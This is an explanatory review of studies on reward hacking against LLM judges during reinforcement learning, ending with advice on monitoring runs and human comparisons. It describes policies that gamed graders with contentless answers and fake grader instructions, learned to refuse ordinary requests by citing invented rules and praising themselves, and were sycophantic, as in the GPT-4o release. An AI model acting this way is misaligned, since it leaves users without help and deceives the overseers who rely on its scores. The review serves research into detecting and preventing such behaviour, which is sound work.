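A developer can measure CHERRL's odds ratio only after training starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) made their predictions before training. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, and the study covers 14 known patterns of this kind, such as bare symbols, random text, unsupported claims to be correct and messages that imitate instructions to the grader.

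A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it. The researchers therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded uses per step, measured on the starting policy. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2.1% of them and that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an exposure of about 3.3.

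On its own, the policy produced only 19 answers out of 174,760 that fell into any of the 14 patterns, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one. So the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of its own correct answers and planted examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the mixture, and the researchers rotated these shares so that every pattern appeared at each level. The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of the runs had no planted examples.

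The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first pattern in 6 of these runs, and the policy's own rate alone in only 2. In 5 of them, the first pattern ranked highest on neither rate.

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the older model accepted them on 13% and 37%. In training on hard problems from the same starting policies, the policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the older model in one.

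Lyu and colleagues then tested the product more directly. They planted only two patterns at a time, choosing pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the two rates. The table shows one run from each pair.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pair 1:* claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| *Pair 1:* unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
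| *Pair 2:* bare symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| *Pair 2:* opening words of a solution | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| *Pair 3:* unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| *Pair 3:* imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure named the first exploited pattern in all six runs. It also gave a rough date, from a formula fitted to the main runs:

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

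An exposure of 2 predicts that exploitation will begin at about step 138, and an exposure of 4 at about step 68. In all six cases, exploitation began within the stated range, but the ranges were wide. For the first pair, the prediction was step 82, with a range from 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60.

### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 runs in which the model learned to exploit a pattern used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which the untrained policy had solved five to seven times, the model didn't learn to exploit any pattern, even with an exposure of 9.4.

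GRPO's group scaling helps explain this. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to a share q of the eight answers in a group and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q) / 7), so the advantage of an accepted answer is

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q) / 7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one answer, q is 1/8 and the advantage is √6.125, or about 2.5. (The earlier GRPO example gave 2.65 for a lone high score because it divided by 8, not 7, when calculating the variance.)

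| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0 |

When the judge wrongly accepts an empty answer, the update reinforces that answer more strongly on a hard problem, where it may be the only one in its group to earn the reward, than on an easy problem, where several correct answers also earn it.

For the policy to learn to exploit a pattern, the judge also has to accept it more often than the policy's average answer. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of answers to hard problems and around 65% of answers to easy ones. A pattern with a 61% acceptance rate is therefore far above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, where training would tend to discourage it. Lyu and colleagues' score was better at separating the patterns the policy exploited from those it didn't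 once they added this comparison.

The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. If it does, training on easier problems would be an awkward remedy, because a policy has little left to learn from problems it already solves.

### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict what happens later in the run. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the policy began to exploit the second pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and by step 300 the second had replaced the first. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate rises to roughly that pattern's own rate. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain, so a judge's most serious flaw may appear second.

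Blocking one pattern did not stop the policy from exploiting the judge. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns about this kind of substitution, although here the flaws are blatant and the judge checks answers against a reference.

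Some judges resisted all these patterns. xVerify, a model with half a billion parameters built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent general model, accepted each on at most 1.5%. These results are reassuring about these 14 patterns, but a more capable policy might find others.

### A judge's doubt becomes a refusal rule

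A judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 runs to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

The judges saw no reference answers and gave each answer a probability of being correct. When a judge accepted everything above 50%, the models learned to answer almost every question, including those they got wrong. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. For one judge, based on Qwen3.5-9B, this meant rejecting anything below about 98%, including the answer that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic,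 which it rated at 96%.

Among Llama's 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama was tested on questions outside the training set and refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. It still named nearly all the present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten the answers.

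To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on the 12 correct answers:

| Correct training answers rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The percentages cover only capitals of former states that each model had known and that were not in training. Llama refused 31% even when the grader rejected none of the 12, because a strict grader makes a model more cautious in general. With a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key, changing the same 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Its overall refusal rate on other questions barely changed, from 8% to 6%, so a developer who monitored only that rate would have missed the loss.

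The trained models also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The models trained with that judge refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

### Why a jury of judges did not help

Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote, a seemingly natural way to remove one judge's odd opinions, and set the threshold so that the jury also accepted 35% of answers. The jury told right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members did, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 decisive answers. The models trained with it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

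The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same correct answers. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer on this dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Voting can cancel errors that differ between judges, but it would not correct most of these errors because the judges shared them.

The result applies to a strict jury. A looser jury, which accepted about as many wrong answers as a single judge at a moderate threshold, would have rejected only two to four of the 12. Yue and Vance did not train with the looser jury, so a jury might still help by letting a developer relax the threshold.

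### Which errors carry over to new questions

Yue and Vance also compared how far different kinds of grading error spread. They divided an error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions:

| Error | Share that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen arbitrarily | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejecting right answers, as strict judges do | 17–27% |
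| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A model can memorise that the judge accepts one particular wrong answer, but this does not help it with other questions. A style bias, however, spreads easily from one question to another, because the model can recognise length and question type anywhere.

A learned style isn't always bad. Training with one judge taught Llama to answer in full sentences, which roughly doubled the length of its answers on one dataset. It then correctly answered about a third of the questions that it had previously got wrong and still answered, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Most of the corrections the researchers read were real, though a few were due to generous grading.

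The judge's information about individual answers hardly carried over. Yue and Vance tried rewarding a model for the answer that at least 20 of its 32 attempts before training agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when there was no such answer. This method used no judge or answer key, yet on average it did about as well on new questions as training with the answer key. The models refused only about 10% of the questions about capitals of former states. The method did worse for Qwen on one dataset, where the model was often confident and wrong, so a developer still needs some labelled questions to set the cut-off.

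### Comparing the three experiments

| Study | Policy | Task | Flaw in the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Following instructions, health questions | Rewards a feature that the researchers chose |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Maths with whole-number answers | Accepts answers with no content |
| Yue and Vance | 7 and 8 billion | Short factual questions | Rejects right answers of a certain kind |

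In the first two studies, the policy had to produce a behaviour before training could reward it. Lyu and colleagues measured in advance how often it did so and showed that this rate mattered. In CHERRL, the added judge gives the bonus whenever it detects the feature, so exposure to the bonus would depend mostly on how often the starting policy produces that feature. That fits the two settings where no hacking appeared, but Wang and colleagues used the odds ratio, which ignores how common a feature is. The two measures could be compared in the same runs.

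In the third study, "I don't know" was always available and always earned half a point, so the policy did not have to discover an exploit. A few wrong rejections were enough to make refusing the better choice for a whole category. Searching for exploitable answers before training would not find this problem. Yue and Vance instead suggest taking questions that the untrained model answers the same way almost every time and counting how many of those answers the judge rejects, by type of question. For Llama, this kind of count predicted fairly well which types the trained model would refuse (a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten types), but it can miss a category hidden inside a larger one. Capital questions as a whole had a low rejection rate because most of them concerned familiar countries.

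All three studies used small models and made the flaw they studied easier to observe than in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues added one bias at a time. Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns, and their 12 exploited runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. Without planted examples, no pattern took hold within 300 steps, though a longer run or a larger policy might behave differently. Yue and Vance's clearest results depend on strict thresholds. At a more moderate threshold, Llama still lost about 40% of the former-state capitals on average with two of the four judges, but single runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

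The tasks are also narrower than most alignment fine-tuning. Only CHERRL includes long, open-ended answers, and a simple text search can find most of its features. A policy that learns to sound authoritative or to leave out inconvenient facts would be harder to detect. Yue and Vance looked for inherited blind spots on one different task, deciding when a model should refuse a request, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories. It therefore remains unknown whether the effect extends beyond factual questions.

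## When a trained model also misleads the benchmark

A developer can look for learned exploits by training on one judge and testing on another. If the policy has learned to exploit a quirk of the training judge, the second judge's score should level off or fall while the training reward keeps rising.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, detected reward hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a separate panel. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a rubric. The panel, three frontier models from different companies, then scored the answers with the same rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. HealthBench supported the panel's scores, as the medical policy's result peaked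 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When gpt-oss-120b was the training judge, the training and panel scores rose together, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

But the judges on the panel all used the same rubrics. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers, even to those of a policy trained with the stronger judge. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

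A second judge can also miss a problem because it shares a bias with the first. Wang and colleagues divide the error in a judge's score into bias and noise. Subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels both the true quality and any shared bias. Suppose a policy gains 3 points with the training judge and 2.5 with the second. The training judge's own bias may explain the 0.5-point difference, but the 2.5 points that both judges report could be a real gain in quality, or a 1-point fall in quality hidden by a shared bias of 3.5.

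*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias cannot make the second judge's score fall while the training judge's score rises. That pattern is therefore good evidence of reward hacking. A rise in both scores is weaker evidence of improvement, because a bias the judges share may be growing.

Researchers sometimes rely on the second judge too much. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) re-scores a policy's answers with two judges from different model families and claims that reward hacking could not have produced the improvement. The two judges disagreed on about 12% of items, which the paper takes as evidence that they score independently. But they could still make the same mistake on many of the other 88%.

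### Training judges to imitate a gold judge

In the March 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the second judge's approval was badly misleading. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's, though this stage mainly reduced badly formatted output.

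Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts but never supplied the reward.

Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge about as well as the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (Krippendorff's α of 0.88 and 0.86).

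All the non-reasoning judges led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold score rose and then fell, as in the earlier over-optimisation experiments. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. None of the four strengths of KL penalty the researchers tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy prevented the hacking.

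The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Their policies also earned nearly the maximum from the training judge, but this time the gold score rose too. It improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score still declined in the end.)

### What the policy had learned

When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the high gold scores, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the answer a 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers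 inspected.

Liu and colleagues had seen answers written to manipulate the score in preliminary tests, so they had already stated in the judge's prompt that such answers were of very poor quality. They then added rules aimed at this particular strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, which has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. The prompts came from a different source, and the judge, GPT-4.1, compared each answer with a reference system's instead of scoring it. Even so, the Llama policy won 89.6% of its creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

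The table gives scores with style control. The second Llama policy comes from a later experiment with a pairwise judge.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

A model that had learned to refuse writing requests therefore scored higher on creative writing than Gemini 2.5. The strategy worked less well on the hard prompts, many of which concern software or mathematics, but the model's score of 39.1 is still remarkable for its size. Nemotron, a fine-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored only 8.2.

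Style control did not help here. It raised the policy's creative writing score, which was 85.6 without it. This makes sense, because style control corrects for length and formatting, not for an invented rule.

### A different exploit under pairwise judging

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compared answers in pairs, using Qwen3-8B as the judges and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the other answers in its group. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores, so they treat this as an initial test.

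The reasoning judge made the same choice as the gold judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge. As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked the reward severely, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge earned high scores from the gold judge.

This policy had instead learned to add requirements that the user had never mentioned, meet them, and repeatedly praise its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as part of the user's request, which put the other answer at a disadvantage.

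Without style control, the policy won 99.2% of its creative writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on the hard prompts. Style control lowered these scores to 90.8% and 86.2%, but the policy still ranked second, behind o3, in both categories.

### Which judges produced high gold scores

Liu and colleagues also varied how they built the pointwise judges. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge before policy training and the gold scores of the policies trained with it.

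| Training judge | Agreement (α) | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Showed similar hacking |
| 8B, full reasoning | 0.89 | Became very high |
| 4B, full reasoning | 0.86 | Became very high |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 0.86 | Better than with brief reasoning |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 0.80 | Showed more severe hacking |
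| 8B, reasoning not copied from the gold judge | 0.86 | Showed similar hacking |

For the rubric test, the gold judge wrote specific criteria for each prompt. These raised the original Qwen3-14B's agreement from 0.42 to 0.61. They also gave the fine-tuned version the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it still learned to exploit it.

Longer reasoning led to higher gold scores. The brief, medium and full versions generated an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. The medium version worked best with the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average its policies had lower gold scores than those from the full version.

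Copying the gold judge's reasoning mattered even more than is clear from these agreement figures. Without that stage, the 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge as closely as the medium-reasoning judge did, but the policies it trained earned high scores only from it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from learning the gold judge's reasoning process as well as its verdicts. But the policies' high gold scores came partly from manipulation, so weaknesses shared by the two judges could also explain the result. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, may inherit its weaknesses, and a policy that exploits them in one judge will then exploit them in the other. If a judge learns only the scores, its weaknesses may be different, and the gold judge can detect when a policy exploits them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but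 if shared weaknesses are the cause, closer imitation made the gold judge a worse check on training.

### What the experiment leaves open

As in the earlier experiments with a gold judge, the gold score does not measure real quality, and Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the policies. This hardly matters for the refusals, since a user who asks for an essay and receives a refusal citing a made-up rule has plainly not been helped. It matters more for judging whether reasoning judges produced any useful improvement before the policies learned to mislead the judges.

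The transfer to Arena-Hard may also be narrower than it first appears. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies scored lower there than the Llama policy, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. Arena-Hard-V2 also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more clearly identified. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the result is weak evidence that the same answers would mislead another company's judge.

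No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest comparison is by Mahmoud and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b itself as a training judge and saw HealthBench scores improve. Their judge checked separate criteria, though, and a refusal would fail most criteria that ask for specific content. Their HealthBench results also seem to end at around step 450, well before the sudden rise that Liu and colleagues observed.

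### Wrong answers that convince several judges

The evidence that exploits can transfer between companies' models is better for mathematics tasks. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those judgments with DPO. The model answered without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94% but did not change its accuracy.

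Other judges then scored the answers from before and after training. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Llama looks like the most resistant judge, but after training it accepted only 65% of the right answers, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Requiring three judges from different companies to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers, with an average of 65% across all three runs.

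Shared errors explain only a small part of the panel's failure. If the three judges had made independent errors at the rates in the table, all three would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. The larger problem is that training made the wrong answers more convincing to each judge separately. The judge Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems without seeing a proposed answer, so it had the necessary ability.

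Zhou used the panel as the reward, training a policy to satisfy all three judges at once, and then tested the policy with Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training. The share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 56% to 85%, a larger increase than when Qwen3-4B alone supplied the reward. The policy's true accuracy did not change.

These conditions are unusually favourable for reward hacking, because a policy that is wrong 80% of the time gives many wrong answers that training can make convincing. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 points in the main experiment.

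The mistakes can be hard to spot without checking every line. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B accepted a solution whose only error was the final sum, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. Any judge that checks mainly whether the method looks plausible could miss the same kind of error.

Wang also found large differences between judges of similar size. With each judge's threshold set to accept 80% of right answers at the start, a half-billion-parameter policy learned to get 47% of its wrong answers past Qwen2.5-7B, 76% past Llama-3.1-8B and 89% past OLMo-2-7B. The judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were harder to fool. These were training judges, so the comparison doesn't measure transfer, but it suggests choosing a test judge for its accuracy on the task as well as its independence from the training judge.

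### Deliberate cheating and changes to benchmarks

People can also mislead a benchmark without training a model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could earn top scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

Arena-Hard now has a second version, which uses newer judges and replaces the old GPT-4 reference system with o3-mini for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. These may have been routine updates rather than a response to the constant answer. GPT-4.1 still gave high scores to both policies that Liu and colleagues trained, although neither had received a reward from it.

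## Checking for divergence and limiting it

Because a trained policy can also mislead judges that never rewarded it, a developer can't rely on another automatic judge alone to notice when the score and real quality come apart. The team also needs evidence that training and selection have not influenced, and it has to set most of this aside before the run starts. A workable order is:

1. Before training, reserve a set of prompts, a judge from another company and a budget for human comparisons. Keep a separate set for the final check, because a test that decides when to stop is no longer unseen.
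2. During training, save checkpoints often and track several signals besides the reward.
3. Decide before the run which results will stop it.
4. Afterwards, have people compare a few finalists with the current model, without telling them which model wrote which answer.

Some human verdicts are also worth collecting before training, as a baseline. If people and the judge both compare 300 pairs of the starting model's answers, and later 300 pairs from a trained checkpoint, the team can see whether the judge still agrees with people as often. A fall in agreement from 75% to 60% would be about four times its standard error, and a good reason to read some of the checkpoint's answers. It wouldn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge, because agreement also falls when a policy's answers become more alike.

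### What each signal can miss

A second judge can miss any flaw that it shares with the training judge, as the gold judge did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Answer length is easy to track, and a sudden rise often means padding. But tracking length doesn't detect self-praise or invented rules, and longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between the length of machine-written summaries and the scores people gave them. Correcting a judge for length on that data lowered its success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. A rise in length is therefore a reason to read the answers, but not enough on its own to justify stopping a run.

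A team needs to count refusals by category, because a policy can refuse nearly every question of one kind while its overall refusal rate stays flat, as Yue and Vance found. Small samples make this difficult. If 500 prompts are spread evenly over 50 categories, each category has ten prompts, and a rise in refusals from 10% to 30% is a change from one prompt to three. Using fewer, larger categories gives bigger samples but may hide a rise confined to one kind of question. The judge's accuracy also needs checking by category, which small samples make difficult too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that this accuracy may be uneven across an evaluation set.

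Tasks with checkable answers provide the signal that is hardest for a policy to exploit, but they don't measure tone or helpfulness, and average accuracy can hide losses on some questions. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition maths, using a rule to check each answer. Overall accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8%. They then divided the test questions into five groups by how well the model did before this training on questions of the same topic and level. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose slightly in the easiest group and fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points in the other four. They conclude that the policy was concentrating on easy questions, but this explains only part of the pattern, because the second-easiest group lost the most.

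KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether it has improved. A policy that learns to check its arithmetic may have the same KL as one that learns to praise itself. KL may be most useful for deciding when to run other checks, because a sudden jump is a sensible time to run the most resource-intensive ones.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule has to allow for noise. A win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their errors are independent. A team that stopped whenever the win rate fell by a point between checkpoints would stop about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. Tracking many signals makes false alarms more common. If ten independent signals each give a false alarm at 5% of checks, at least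 one will give a false alarm at about 40% of checks.

One reasonable rule is to pause training when any signal is more than two standard errors below its earlier level at two checks in a row. People then read a sample of answers before the team decides whether to continue. The exact thresholds matter less than agreeing on them early, because a bad result is easy to explain away after weeks of training.

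OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release in which favourable metrics outweighed testers' doubts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

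Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured it. The company chose the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions and released the update. Two days after completing the rollout, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began a full rollback.

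OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the model, but whether to act on that was harder to judge before the release than afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that the company's process covers hundreds of signals, and says that strange models are common during development and that the cause is often hard to identify. A team that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. An easier first step would be to measure the behaviour that makes testers uneasy. In this case, they could have written 100 prompts in which the user was wrong or upset, and counted how often the old and new models simply agreed.

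### Comparing the finalists with people

Suppose people really prefer a new checkpoint to the current model in 55% of comparisons. The usual standard for detecting this is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means that the test has an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size. The number of comparisons needed is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 780

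The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The number needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| True win rate | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

(The earlier figure of 4,600 votes for a win rate of 51.4% was for a sample that would detect the difference only half the time. For 80% power, it would be about 9,500.)

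With 100 comparisons, a team would detect a true win rate of 55% about 17% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would mean very little. The 780 comparisons should also use 780 different prompts, because verdicts on the same prompt are not independent. If people call a third of the comparisons ties and the team leaves these out, it needs about 1,170 in total. At three minutes each, that is nearly 60 hours of work, which is practical for a final decision but not for every checkpoint.

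The team should first use the automatic signals to choose two or three finalists, then have people compare their answers in random order and without model names. The comparison should also include the current model, because all the finalists may be worse than what users already have.

People can still choose the wrong model. A blind comparison would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the users in the A/B tests liked it. Raters should therefore also answer specific questions, such as whether an answer contains a factual error or endorses a user's mistake.

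### Correcting many judge verdicts with a few human ones

A team can get more out of each human verdict by combining it with judge verdicts. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), a small sample with verdicts from both people and the judge provides an estimate of the judge's bias. The team then subtracts this bias from the judge's average on a much larger sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate as

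estimate = judge's average on N prompts − average of (judge − human) on n prompts

and its 95% interval as

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N)

For example, suppose the judge prefers a new checkpoint on 60% of 5,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, the judge prefers it 61% of the time and people prefer it 54% of the time. The judge overstates the win rate by 7 points on this sample, so the corrected win rate is 53%. The uncorrected estimate, 60% ± 1.4 points, looks much more precise, but its interval excludes the 54% measured from people's preferences.

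The correction is also more precise than the human verdicts alone if the judge agrees with people often enough. If they agree on 75% of the 400 prompts, PPI gives an interval of ±5.0 points, slightly wider than the ±4.9 from the human verdicts alone. A later version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, with less weight on the judge when it is less informative. In this example, it gives 53.5% ± 4.3 points, as precise as about 520 human verdicts. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of the prompts, the interval would shrink to ±3.1.

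Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human verdict is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human verdicts without the judge. They prove that no unbiased method can do better when the verdicts are binary and people label a random sample. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels. This is the usual situation for a frontier model, which may well be better than any model available to judge it.

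The factor of two doesn't strictly apply to a contest between similar checkpoints, because each checkpoint wins about half its comparisons and any useful judge agrees with people more than half the time. The limit based on ρ still applies. If the judge errs equally often in both directions and agrees with people in a fraction *a* of comparisons, then ρ = 2*a* − 1. The table shows what this would save on the 780 comparisons.

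| Judge's agreement with people | ρ² | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 660 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 280 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched about 70% of the votes in Han and Kim's 2026 data. At that level of agreement, even a judge that ranks models well would save only about one human comparison in six. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit on savings from GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, which was close to a factor of two for some models but never above it. A judge can save more when judging is much easier than doing the task. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four.

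The correction is needed even for a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time, because its scores can still be biased by 5 points in either direction, and the bias may differ between models. A weak judge can even reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers is marked as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

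The judge's bias depends on the model being scored, so human verdicts on an earlier checkpoint can't correct the scores of a new one. The team has to collect new verdicts on the finalists' answers, especially if training may have taught the policy to exploit the judge.

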